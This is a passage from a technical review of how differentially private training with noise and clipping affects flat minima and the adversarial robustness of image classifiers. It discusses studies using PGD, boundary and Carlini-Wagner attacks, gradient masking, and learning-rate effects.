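The training loss and the accuracy on ordinary test images with black corners are unaffected. But an attacker who shifts the input by 0.5 along the accumulated weight vector moves the output by 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6, while changing each of the 10,000 inputs by only about 0.005. A shift of the same size in a random direction would typically move the output by 0.016, so testing the model with random noise would reveal almost nothing.

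Gradient noise can therefore make a linear model steeper. The example is a worst case in some ways, because it leaves out weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and would limit their random drift. Weight decay doesn't use the data, so it doesn't reduce privacy.

*Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to stop noise from accumulating in the weights. Ordinary perturbed gradient descent adds a fresh random vector ξₙ₊₁ to the weights at each step. The anticorrelated version adds ξₙ₊₁ − ξₙ, which subtracts the previous step's noise while adding the new. The weights then contain only the latest noise vector, so the method amounts to computing gradients at randomly perturbed weights, which restores the penalty on Tr(H).

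"Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization" compares independent and anticorrelated noise on a simple loss, ½v²‖u‖², where v is a number and u is a vector. Every point with v = 0 has zero loss, so these minima form a valley floor, where the curvature is ‖u‖². Gradient descent stops wherever it first reaches the floor. When u has many coordinates, independent noise then increases the curvature, because a random step in many dimensions nearly always makes a vector longer. In a simulation with 100 dimensions, ‖u‖² rose to more than four times its starting value with independent noise and fell to less than a quarter of it with anticorrelated noise.

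A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. Anticorrelated noise led to flatter minima and better test accuracy than independent noise, and Orvieto and colleagues found no level of independent noise that matched it. Standard DP-SGD draws its noise independently at every step, so this is evidence against assuming that privacy noise leads to flat minima.

### The implicit bias of Noisy-SGD

A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to end at a particular kind of solution when many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. Gradient noise adds no explicit penalty, but it could change this bias. Sander and colleagues studied whether it does using Noisy-SGD, which is DP-SGD without clipping.

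Their ImageNet network had 25 million weights, and every run lasted 72,000 steps. They scaled the noise so that its standard deviation in the averaged gradient was 0.0006 per weight for every batch size, which gives a noise vector of length about 3. That is four times the noise in their DP-SGD comparison runs. Small batches kept their advantage even though they processed fewer images in the same number of steps. But training is easier with Noisy-SGD than with DP-SGD, because Noisy-SGD's gradients grew during training, while clipping would have limited their length to at most 1. The experiment measured accuracy on ordinary images, which is only indirect evidence about smoothness.

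The theoretical analysis uses simpler models. In least squares, which fits a linear model by minimizing squared error, the weights settle into a distribution around the usual solution if there are more examples than weights. Gaussian noise widens this distribution most in the directions where the training inputs vary least. In the extreme case, the inputs don't vary at all along some direction, and the weights follow a random walk along it, so their spread never stops growing.

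With more weights than examples, constant noise keeps the weights from ever converging. Sander and colleagues therefore analysed noise that shrinks as the loss does. They proved that the expected squared distance between the noisy path and the ordinary SGD path is at most

(step size) × (number of weights) × (noise variance) × (loss accumulated over training).

If training is fast and the noise small, both methods end near the same solution, which is the one with the shortest weight vector.

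The most striking result concerns diagonal linear networks. These toy networks still compute a linear function β·x, but they build each coefficient of β from two trainable weights, as w₊² − w₋². This changes the implicit bias. If the weights start small, training favours sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are close to zero. Ordinary SGD behaves as if it had started from smaller weights than it did, so it finds sparser solutions than gradient descent on the full dataset. Sander and colleagues proved that Gaussian noise of variance σ² shrinks the effective starting size further, by a factor of

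exp(−2γσ² · accumulated loss),

where γ is the step size. The noise also shifts the effective starting point, which works against sparsity. In their experiment, with 40 examples and 100 inputs of which only five mattered, the shrinking had the larger effect. Noisy-SGD ended closer to the true sparse solution than SGD did.

This analysis doesn't cover DP-SGD. The noise it studies fades as the loss falls, so it gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, and these networks diverge if the noise is kept constant. The noise on each weight is also proportional to the weight. Raising a number by 10% and then lowering it by 10% leaves 99% of it, so proportional noise gradually shrinks any weight that the data don't constrain. DP-SGD doesn't have this effect because it adds the same amount of noise to every weight, regardless of the weight's size.

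Even a stronger bias towards sparse solutions would help against some attacks and not others. Suppose the only training example is x = (2, 1) with y = 2. The sparse solution β = (1, 0) and the shortest solution β = (0.8, 0.4) both fit it. If an attacker can change each coordinate of x by up to 0.1, the output moves by up to 0.1 for the sparse solution and 0.12 for the shortest. If the attacker can instead make a change of Euclidean length 0.1, the output moves by up to 0.1 for the sparse solution and 0.089 for the shortest.

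DP-SGD clips gradients as well as adding noise. In *Inference and Interference*, Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023) studied the two separately and found that gradient descent can recover from the errors that noise introduces if the gradients aren't clipped. Clipping appeared to do more damage than noise, especially in large networks. This is consistent with gradients pulling displaced weights back, since clipping limits the pull however far the weights have moved.

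*Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (Hussain and Fang, 2025) reviews earlier work in which private training led to sharper minima in some settings and flatter ones in others. In their own small study, Hussain and Fang trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ε between 16 and 64. Sharpness was consistently lower with more noise. But at the largest step size, the private runs with ε = 32 and ε = 64 settled above the threshold at which ordinary gradient descent stabilizes. At smaller step sizes, private training was so slow that sharpness was still rising when the runs ended. Hussain and Fang think that privacy noise may delay sharpening instead of preventing it. They used a single clipping norm, so their results can't separate the effect of clipping from that of noise.

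### Why flat minima need not be smooth functions

Flatness and smoothness are easy to confuse because there is a real connection between them. If the first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, then changing x by d has the same effect as leaving x alone and changing W by

Wdxᵀ/‖x‖².

If this change of weights barely raises a model's loss, the corresponding change of input barely raises it either. But when W is large, even a small input change corresponds to a large weight change. Flatness is also typically averaged over the training examples, and often over random directions, while an attacker needs only one input and one direction that raises the loss.

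Two models can also compute the same function and differ in flatness. Suppose a network with weights u and v predicts y as uvx. It computes 2x both when u = v = √2 and when u = 4 and v = 0.5. At x = 1, the trace of the Hessian is 2(u² + v²), which is 8 for the first pair and 32.5 for the second. The second minimum is about four times as sharp, but both models give an attacker the same outputs.

In classification, the loss can even become flatter with respect to the weights while the predicted probability becomes steeper with respect to the input. Suppose a model with one weight w gives an example with x = 1 the correct label with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The curvature of the loss with respect to w is p(1 − p). Raising w from 2 to 6 increases p from 0.88 to 0.998 and divides the curvature by about 43. But it triples the steepest slope of the probability with respect to x, which is w/4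 and occurs at the decision boundary.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in other researchers' robustness certificate, a formula that turns the flatness of the last layer into a supposedly safe radius around each input. The argument for the formula assumed that every example's gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss, but only the average gradient has to be zero. Opazo's counterexample has three training records, all with x = 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, and the three gradients cancel although none of them is zero. Moving x from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss on a record labelled 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times the rise of 0.000011 that the formula allows.

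The same error matters in trained networks. Opazo took five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and shifted the values that feed the last layer by up to 0.3% of their length, in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In all 10,240 combinations of model and image, the loss rose by more than the formula's curvature term. A corrected formula keeps the gradient and is valid for changes to those last-layer values. To cover changes to the input, it also needs a Lipschitz bound on all the earlier layers, so one has to prove smoothness separately before flatness can contribute to a certificate.

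*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reaches a compatible conclusion from experiments with adversarial training. It states that flatness of the ordinary loss "cannot be expected to correlate with robustness". The paper instead measures flatness by how much the loss on adversarial examples changes when the weights change. Smaller changes tend to go with higher robustness, but this measure already includes an attack on the inputs.

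### Flat minima that tolerate privacy noise

Flatness still helps private training, because a model at a flat minimum loses less accuracy when noise displaces its weights. Several methods are therefore designed to find flat minima.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DPlis*, replaced the loss at parameters θ with its average over Gaussian changes to θ. In their illustrative example, the loss has one flat and one sharp minimum, both with values near zero. DP-SGD sometimes ended near the sharp minimum, where a little noise raised the loss steeply, so results varied a lot between runs. Enough averaging removed the sharp minimum. On image datasets, the method often improved the accuracy of private models by 1 to 6 percentage points.

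Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. In private training, both this gradient and the one used to find the uphill direction need noise, because both use the data. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) report in *Differentially Private Sharpness-Aware Training* that this doubles ε and δ compared with DP-SGD under simple accounting. They instead choose the uphill direction using the previous step's noisy gradient, which is already private, so reusing it adds no privacy loss.

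Park and colleagues also showed that flatness reduces the damage from clipping. Near a minimum, the length of a record's gradient is at most roughly the sharpness times the distance to the minimum, so fewer gradients exceed the clipping norm in a flat region. When they trained a model on handwritten digits with DP-SGD, the share of gradients above the clipping norm fell from 86% in the first epoch to 14% in the fortieth.

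Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Initialization*, found that with this method flatness peaked early in training and then declined, particularly at small ε. They stopped optimizing flatness at that point and switched to ordinary DP-SGD. They spent most of the privacy budget on the first phase because noise disrupts the search for flatness more than it disrupts ordinary DP-SGD. At ε = 1, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 6%.

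Developers can also look for flatness before training on the private data. *DPAdapter* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues) first trained a network on a public image dataset with a modified form of SAM, which uses a large batch to find the uphill direction and a small one for the update. It then fine-tuned the network with DP-SGD on three other image datasets. At ε = 4, average accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 72.9% after ordinary pre-training. The paper also reports "robust accuracy", meaning accuracy after Gaussian noise is added to the weights. A model could score well on that test and still misclassify an image after a small change to its pixels.

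## What happens when models trained with DP-SGD are attacked?

Two early studies compared image classifiers trained with and without DP-SGD, and in both, the ones trained with DP-SGD were usually easier to fool. In the first study, heavy noise also seemed to make a model more robust in some settings, but the second study traced this apparent gain to the attack failing.

### Five measures of robustness

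Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their private version used a noise multiplier of 1.3 and a clipping norm of 1, which gave ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. It classified 96.5% of unaltered test digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for the version trained with ordinary SGD.

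They first attacked both models using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step,

x′ = x + s · sign(∇ₓL),

where s is the most that any pixel may change on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Under FGSM, the accuracy gap between the two models widened from 2.6 points to as much as 15.4. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger. It takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than s. The table gives accuracy after 40 steps.

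| Attack size s | Ordinary SGD | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The gap closes again at large sizes only because neither model has much accuracy left to lose.

The third measure was the distance from each image to the nearest decision boundary. Tursynbek and colleagues estimated it by dividing the gap between the correct class's score and another class's by the rate at which the gap shrinks as the image changes. For example, a gap of 2 that shrinks at a rate of 20 puts the boundary 0.1 away. The average Euclidean distance was 1.65 for the private model and 1.97 for the ordinary one. The fourth measure was the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels (not the weights, as in the discussion of flat minima). Its largest value was about 100 times as high in the private model as in the ordinary one.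 Earlier work had linked such high curvature to fragility.

The last measure was accuracy on MNIST-C, a version of the test set with common corruptions such as blur and fog rather than changes made by an attacker. The ordinary model averaged 90.7% and the private one 74.7%, but the gap depended heavily on the type of corruption.

| Corruption | Ordinary SGD | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99.1% | 96.5% |
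| Motion blur | 95.9% | 85.9% |
| Frost | 94.1% | 30.6% |
| Brightness | 96.7% | 27.6% |
| Fog | 91.6% | 27.0% |

Brightness, fog and frost all lighten the black background, which is almost never light in ordinary digit images. Noise that accumulated in weights the training data don't constrain could therefore produce this pattern, but Tursynbek and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They also tried CIFAR-10, training only the last three layers of a network whose earlier layers they had pretrained on similar photographs. The private model reached 70.1% accuracy and the ordinary one 81.3%. Tursynbek and colleagues considered this gap large enough to make a comparison under attack "uninformative", so they measured only boundary distance and curvature. The private model's boundaries were about 11% closer. (The raw distances contain an error, since the average Euclidean distance comes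 out shorter than the ℓ∞ one, which is impossible.)

### An apparent gain at high noise

When Tursynbek and colleagues raised the noise multiplier σ, accuracy under FGSM fell faster. Raising the clipping norm C had the same effect, because the standard deviation of the noise is σC. To isolate the effect of clipping, they then varied C while holding the noise fixed, and found that smaller clipping norms gave less robust models. This doesn't quite isolate clipping, because a smaller C also shrinks the gradients relative to the noise.

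When the clipping norm C was 3 or higher, accuracy unexpectedly levelled off as the attack grew stronger, and it did so at a higher level for larger values of C. Tursynbek and colleagues interpreted this as a setting in which privacy and robustness don't conflict, and suggested that gradient noise had helped training escape poor solutions.

A plateau like this is suspicious, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any digit into the same uniform grey square. A classifier must give all those squares the same label, which will be wrong for about 90% of the digits. If measured accuracy stays well above 10% under perturbations of that size, the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

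### The same models under three attacks

Boenisch and colleagues repeated the experiment with more kinds of attack. They trained a LeNet variant and a custom convolutional network on MNIST for 50 epochs with a learning rate of 0.05. They used noise multipliers of 0, 1.3, 2 or 3 and clipping norms of 1, 3, 5 or 10. For each test, they attacked 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly.

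Under PGD, every private LeNet was easier to fool than the ordinary one. With σ = 1.3 and C = 1, the private custom network was at least as robust as its ordinary counterpart, but it was less robust at high clipping norms. But with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, the attack's success rate on the custom network at s = 0.3 rose for about ten steps and then levelled off below 100%, however many more steps the attack took.

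The boundary attack uses only the labels the model gives, not its gradients. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and takes random steps along the decision boundary towards the original image. The table shows how often it succeeded with changes of Euclidean length 1 and 2.

| σ | C | LeNet, length 1 | LeNet, length 2 | Custom, length 1 | Custom, length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
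| Ordinary SGD | None | 27.5% | 79.4% | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 38.0% | 71.3% | 19.5% | 65.2% |
| 1.3 | 1 | 38.5% | 75.7% | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 36.3% | 76.7% | 22.6% | 72.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 40.9% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 74.1% |
| 1.3 | 3 | 41.3% | 81.3% | 26.6% | 77.6% |
| 1.3 | 5 | 49.7% | 82.1% | 51.3% | 94.2% |
| 0 | 10 | 41.2% | 77.9% | 17.0% | 71.7% |
| 1.3 | 10 | 57.2% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
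| 2 | 10 | 65.2% | 94.7% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 91.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

The two custom networks that had seemed to resist PGD were the easiest to fool, at 98.3% and 93.6%. By contrast, private training with C = 1 did little harm. Those models were somewhat easier to fool than the ordinary ones at length 1 and somewhat harder at length 2.

The four models of each design with σ = 1.3 have the same ε, because the clipping norm doesn't enter the privacy accounting. Yet the attack's success rate against the custom network at length 1 ranges from 21.6% to 86.9%. The models differ in how much noise reaches their weights. At each step, noise moves an unconstrained weight by about ησC/B. Over the 12,000 training steps, this random drift adds up to about 0.03 per weight with σ = 1.3 and C = 1, and about 0.66 with σ = 3 and C = 10.

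The third method, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that fools the model by minimizing the squared length of the change plus a penalty for failing. Boenisch and colleagues recorded how large the changes had to be for every attack to succeed. For LeNet, this was 1.21 with ordinary SGD, 1.06 with σ = 1.3 and C = 1, and 0.15 with σ = 3 and C = 10. For the custom network, the same settings gave 1.20, 1.37 and 0.50. Under this attack too, models trained with noise and a high clipping norm were less robust, while the custom network trained with a small clipping norm was slightly more robust than the same network trained with ordinary SGD.

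### Gradient masking

PGD stalled because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Suppose a model with one input, x, gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2000x)). At x = 0.1, the probability of the wrong label is e^(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. The steepness that makes the model fragile therefore also leaves PGD with no direction to move in. But lowering x by slightly more than 0.1 flips the label, which an attacker can soon discover by trying different values.

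Boenisch and colleagues found both symptoms in their private models. At the first dense layer, gradients ranged from −10 to 10 in ordinary networks and from −200 to 200 in private custom ones. The private models also had more gradients that were exactly zero.

They then deliberately chose settings that would mask gradients, using the custom network with σ = 2 and clipping norms of 5, 6 and 7. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed changes of size 1.34, 1.64 and 1.82 for these models, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary model, so they looked more robust. But they looked less robust under the boundary attack, which succeeded against 95.3%, 80.7% and 82.7% of images with changes of size 1, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary model. The Carlini–Wagner attack also follows gradients, so masking probably distorted its results too. Some of the "adversarial examples" it produced against the model with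 a clipping norm of 7 were entirely black images.

Researchers have a list of checks for gradient masking, most of which come from 2018 work by Athalye and colleagues. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applies five of these checks to a defended classifier whose gradients appear healthy. The table compares that classifier's accuracy under attack with the results for the deliberately masked private models.

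| Check | Classifier with healthy gradients | Masked private models |
|---|---|---|
| More steps help the attacker | Accuracy 76.8% after one step, 44.8% after 40 | Attack stalled |
| A larger size limit helps | Accuracy fell from 44.8% at 8/255 to 8.1% at 64/255 | Attack stalled |
| With no effective limit, the attack always succeeds | Accuracy 0% | Passed |
| Attacks that use the model's gradients beat attacks that don't | Accuracy 44.8% with gradients, 70.1% with examples made on another model | The boundary attack often beat PGD |
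| Random search finds nothing that PGD missed | Nothing in 100,000 random tries per image | Not tested |

The models with masked gradients passed the third check, so passing one check proves little. The comparison with gradient-free attacks is particularly useful because masking doesn't affect those attacks, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out. An attacker with full access to the model should do better than one without it, so if the gradient-free attack succeeds more often, the gradient attack isn't working properly.

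*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites Boenisch and colleagues for an increase in attack success from 19% to 95% but wrongly presents it as membership inference, a privacy attack. The figures come from the boundary attack, and the 95% is for one of the models with deliberately masked gradients.

### Attacks borrowed from another model

Adversarial examples made on one model often fool another. An attacker without access to a private model could therefore train a substitute, make adversarial examples on it, and use them against the private model. Boenisch and colleagues tested such transfers between custom networks with different privacy settings.

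Adversarial examples made on ordinary models fooled private models more often than the reverse. Examples transferred even better between private models, at least when they came from models with clipping norms of 1 or 3. Models with high clipping norms were the most vulnerable to examples made on other models, but examples made on them worked poorly on other models. PGD's changes to the image formed connected patches on the ordinary network but looked like random speckle on the more private networks.

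The size of the changes explains part of the asymmetry in the Carlini–Wagner results. That attack stops at the smallest change that works, which was often smaller for private models, and a smaller change is less likely to fool other models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because PGD examples showed the same trends and all had the same limit, s = 0.3. A steep function would account for the rest. Almost any change to the input moves its output a lot, including a change designed for another model, while the particular change that fools it most easily may have no effect on a different network.

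### When the private model is also less accurate

In the experiments of Tursynbek and colleagues, the private model was also less accurate before any attack. This makes robust accuracy hard to interpret, because images a model already gets wrong count against it whatever the attacker does. Counting only the images each model initially got right removes this effect. Under PGD at s = 0.1, the private LeNet still classified about 63% of these images correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary one, so the initial errors don't account for the gap in robust accuracy.

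Lower accuracy may still matter indirectly. A model that has learned less often has lower confidence in its correct predictions, so a smaller change to the input is enough to flip them. An ordinary network stopped early, at 96.5% accuracy, might be just as vulnerable to attack as the private one. Neither study trained such a control, so their results can't separate fragility caused directly by clipping and noise from fragility found in any undertrained network.

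The bias can also favour the private model. Boenisch and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would have scored as perfectly robust in their tests. They don't report each model's accuracy, and this omission matters most at C = 10, where the noise is heaviest.

### Later tests

Few later studies have attacked DP-SGD models directly. Among them, *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) tests the largest image models. The paper is better known for its tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers, which were private and more robust than ordinary ones. For a harder test, Bu and Zhang trained two models pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and a vision transformer with 6 million, to detect smiles in CelebA, a set of over 200,000 photographs of faces. They did not tune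 these models carefully for robustness.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Under PGD at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 91.9% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-18, private | 80.1% to 88.5% | 0.5% to 1.3% |
| Transformer, ordinary | 92.9% | 0.1% |
| Transformer, private | 92.1% to 92.3% | 1.4% to 10.4% |

The transformers come close to providing the missing control because their accuracy without an attack is nearly equal. Training with DP-SGD didn't make them easier to fool at this size, but they had almost no robustness to lose. At 4/255, accuracy fell to zero for all the transformers. The 10.4% could reflect a little extra robustness or a little gradient masking, and it would take a gradient-free attack to tell which.

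The private ResNets matched the ordinary one under one kind of attack but did worse under another, which limited the Euclidean length of the change to each image. Of the images that each network had classified correctly before this second attack, the ordinary network still classified 73% correctly, and the private ones between 59% and 67%.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, attacked models with ε = 3 using PGD at 4/255. Accuracy fell from 97% to 95% on MNIST and from 58% to 3% on CIFAR-10. They list no ordinary models for comparison, so the CIFAR-10 drop alone is little evidence of how privacy affects robustness. Bu and Zhang cite an ordinary ResNet-50 whose accuracy falls from 76% to 0% on ImageNet at the same attack size.

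Xu and Chen got a more informative result by making the digit 5 rare in the training data. With 3,000 training examples of it, the private model recognized 97% of test fives with or without an attack. With 100 examples, it recognized 71% without an attack and 60% under one. Privately trained models already learn rare classes less well, and here the attack also made the model misclassify more of the fives it had recognized.

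Xu and Chen also prove an upper bound on the loss of a two-layer network under attack. The bound contains a term proportional to the noise and to the square root of the number of training steps, the same growth as in a random walk of the weights. They conclude that noise can make a model more vulnerable. But an upper bound can rise without the loss rising, so the theorem shows how noise could do harm without proving that it does.

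A trade-off between privacy and robustness can also appear without any noise. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied face-recognition models with defences against attackers who try to reconstruct the training faces. Three of these defences were designed to reduce how much a model depends on its training images. Torp and colleagues found that such defences don't lower the standard measure of that dependence. But the better the three worked against reconstruction, the easier the models were to fool, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear (R² = 0.95). Torp and colleagues then trained a model to rely on patterns that help classification but that small changes can destroy, which cut successful reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%. None of these defences is DP-SGD, so the result suggests a possible mechanism but isn't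 direct evidence about training noise.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a deliberately altered prompt fools a privately trained language model more easily than an ordinary one. Bu and Zhang listed language models as future work in 2022. Since then, *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) has measured leakage from privately fine-tuned models, and *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) has measured stereotyping, but neither includes this test.

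## Why are some private models robust and others fragile?

Bu and Zhang used DP-SGD to train CIFAR-10 classifiers that were harder to fool than ordinary ones, whereas the two early studies mostly found the opposite. In Bu and Zhang's experiments, robustness depended most on how far each training step moved the weights, which the user can change without changing ε. Clipping, pretraining and the noise itself also affect robustness, and researchers disagree about which of them help.

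### The same ε at eight learning rates

Bu and Zhang took SimCLRv2, an image network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-10. They scaled every example's gradient to the same length, fixed ε at 2, and tried eight learning rates. They attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 2/255. The table shows five of the eight learning rates. The last column gives the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct under attack.

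| Learning rate | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.4% | 75.5% | 89% |
| 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% | 91% |
| 1/16 | 91.8% | 78.9% | 86% |
| 1/4 | 92.5% | 58.3% | 63% |
| 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% | 29% |

Someone who tuned this model for ordinary accuracy would choose a rate of 1/2. At that rate, the model's accuracy is about 3 points higher than at 1/64 without an attack, but 54 points lower under attack.

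The lowest learning rates in the sweep gave some of the most robust models. This is evidence against an explanation in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that clipping and noise slow training and so leave decision boundaries less smooth. If slow training were the problem, the lowest learning rates should have given the most fragile models.

Ordinary training was also sensitive to the learning rate, with accuracy under attack ranging from 41.8% to 79.6%. The best ordinary model classified 94.3% of images correctly without an attack. The best private model was 1.5 points more robust than that model but almost 5 points less accurate. Bu and Zhang call private models Pareto optimal, meaning that any ordinary model with higher accuracy must be less robust. In this sweep, only two of the eight private settings meet this definition, because the best ordinary model beats the other six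 on both measures.

Private training looks better against larger attacks. Bu and Zhang searched for the settings that gave the highest accuracy under attacks of size 2/255, then tested the resulting models against attacks of other sizes.

| Attack size | Private, ε = 2 | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 94.3% |
| 2/255 | 81.1% | 79.8% |
| 4/255 | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| 8/255 | 39.6% | 8.1% |

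The private model's 31-point lead at 8/255 is large, but the two models also differ in accuracy on unattacked inputs. In the learning-rate sweep, every ordinary model was at least 93.8% accurate, and no private model was above 92.7%. An ordinary model with accuracy five points lower might resist large attacks just as well.

The ε of 2 also covers only one training run. Demelius et al. (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, stress that any tuning of the settings leaks additional information. If a developer tries eight learning rates on private data and keeps the best model, the privacy guarantee is weaker than the final run's ε indicates.

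### Why smaller steps help

If every gradient is longer than the clipping norm C, one step of DP-SGD changes the weights by

−(ηC/B) · (sum of gradients scaled to length 1 + σz),

where η is the learning rate, B the batch size, σ the noise multiplier and z Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Only the product ηC matters, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing.

Bu and Zhang's settings suggest that robustness depends on the product of the learning rate η and the clipping norm C, although they recommend a small clipping norm with a large learning rate. Their most accurate private model used η = 4 and C = 0.1, a product of 0.4, and scored 33.2% at 2/255. That is between the 58.3% and 27.0% that the sweep gave at rates of 1/4 and 1/2. For their robust model, they list η = 1/16 and C = 1/4 in one place, a product of 1/64, which is also the best rate in the sweep. (Elsewhere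 they list a different pair for what seems to be the same model.) With the first pair, the robust model's steps were about 26 times smaller than the most accurate model's. With optimizers such as Adam and RMSprop, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, C cancels out almost entirely.

Smaller steps leave less noise in the weights. A last layer is a linear classifier, and multiplying all its weights by the same positive number doesn't change its decisions, so robustness depends on how large the part of the weights that comes from the data is relative to the accumulated noise. Larger steps increase both at first, but the part from the data stops growing once the model fits, while the noise keeps building up, as in the random-walk example.

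Bu and Zhang came close to isolating this effect when they trained the last layer with η = 4 and C = 0.1 at three values of ε, so the main difference between the runs was the amount of noise.

| ε | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (most noise) | 92.9% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 9.7% |
| 8 (least noise) | 93.6% | 28.1% |

The three models are almost equally accurate, so the large differences under attack can't be because some learned much less than others. This is good evidence that noise makes a model easier to fool when the steps are large.

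Noise can't be the only cause of fragility, because ordinary models also lost robustness at high learning rates. A likely reason is that gradient descent first learns from the directions in which the inputs vary most. With more or larger steps, it also learns from directions in which they vary little, where an attacker's small change can have a large effect. A low learning rate would then work much like stopping training early.

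### Were the attacks strong enough?

Bu and Zhang used four attacks: FGSM, PGD, BIM (a close relative of PGD) and APGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size). All four follow the model's gradients, so they can't rule out gradient masking. Choosing settings by accuracy under PGD could even favour models with masked gradients.

However, masking doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Accuracy didn't level off as the attack grew. For the robust model at ε = 2, it kept falling after 8/255, to 1.2% at 16/255. PGD's step size of 0.1 was more than six times the limit of 4/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but APGD, which sets its step size automatically, gave the same 68.9% accuracy.

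The choice of attack mattered more on Fashion-MNIST, where PGD had mainly overstated the ordinary model's robustness. Switching from PGD to APGD at 4/255 lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 64.4% to 53.4%, and that of the private model with ε = 2 from 69.7% to 67.1%. Testing with the boundary attack, which exposed the masked models in the earlier study, would still be worthwhile.

### How clipping can move a decision boundary

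In Bu and Zhang's theory, the robustness of private models comes from clipping rather than noise. The theory covers two classes of points that each follow a bell curve, one wider than the other. For a one-dimensional example, suppose class −1 is centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and class +1 is centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The classifier predicts +1 when x + b is positive, so its boundary is at −b, and training adjusts only the intercept b.

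The most accurate boundary is at about −0.50, well towards the narrow class, because points from the wide class often fall that far out. But small changes to x can then push points from the narrow class across the boundary. Against an attacker who can shift x by up to 0.2, the best boundary is at −0.36.

| Boundary | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy when x can shift by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 98.2% | 94.1% |
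| −0.36 | 97.7% | 95.6% |

Ordinary training doesn't stay at the robust boundary. The wide class has more points far on the wrong side, and their large gradients push the boundary towards the narrow class. A very small clipping norm cuts all the gradients to the same length, so a badly misclassified point has no more influence than any other. If the classes are equally common, the gradients cancel out at the robust boundary and training can stay there.

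Bu and Zhang prove that, for a given attack, any decision boundary between the most accurate boundary and the most robust one is more robust than the most accurate. Their proof applies to shifts of up to 0.64 in this example. In a simulation with ε = 15, DP-SGD ended near the most robust boundary for shifts of 0.075. When they removed the noise but kept the clipping, the boundary settled in about the same place on average, so clipping produced the robustness in this simulation and the noise only made the result more variable.

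The argument explains why training could stay at a robust boundary, but not why it would get there. If all the clipped gradients have the same length and the classes are equally common, their pushes cancel at every boundary, not just at the robust one. The effect also depends on one class being wider than the other, since with equal widths the most accurate boundary is already the most robust.

The effect may not be large in real networks. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) shows that clipping can keep SGD from settling where the true gradient is zero, and Bu and Zhang's shifted boundary is an example of that bias. But the paper also reports that gradients in private training are spread fairly symmetrically, which cancels much of the bias.

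More importantly, this theory keeps the weights fixed, so noise can't accumulate in them. The theory therefore leaves out the main way noise could make a model steeper.

### What happens when the weights grow

Xu and Chen study that growth in a two-layer network. In their model, each input consists of two patches. One contains a feature that identifies the class, a fixed vector u, and the other contains random values. They define the feature-to-noise ratio as

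FNR = ‖u‖/σₙ,

where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise that DP-SGD adds to the averaged gradient. A strong feature produces gradients that stand out from the noise, and a weak one gets lost in it.

Their upper bound on the loss without an attack includes a privacy term proportional to

m/(γ · Λ · FNR),

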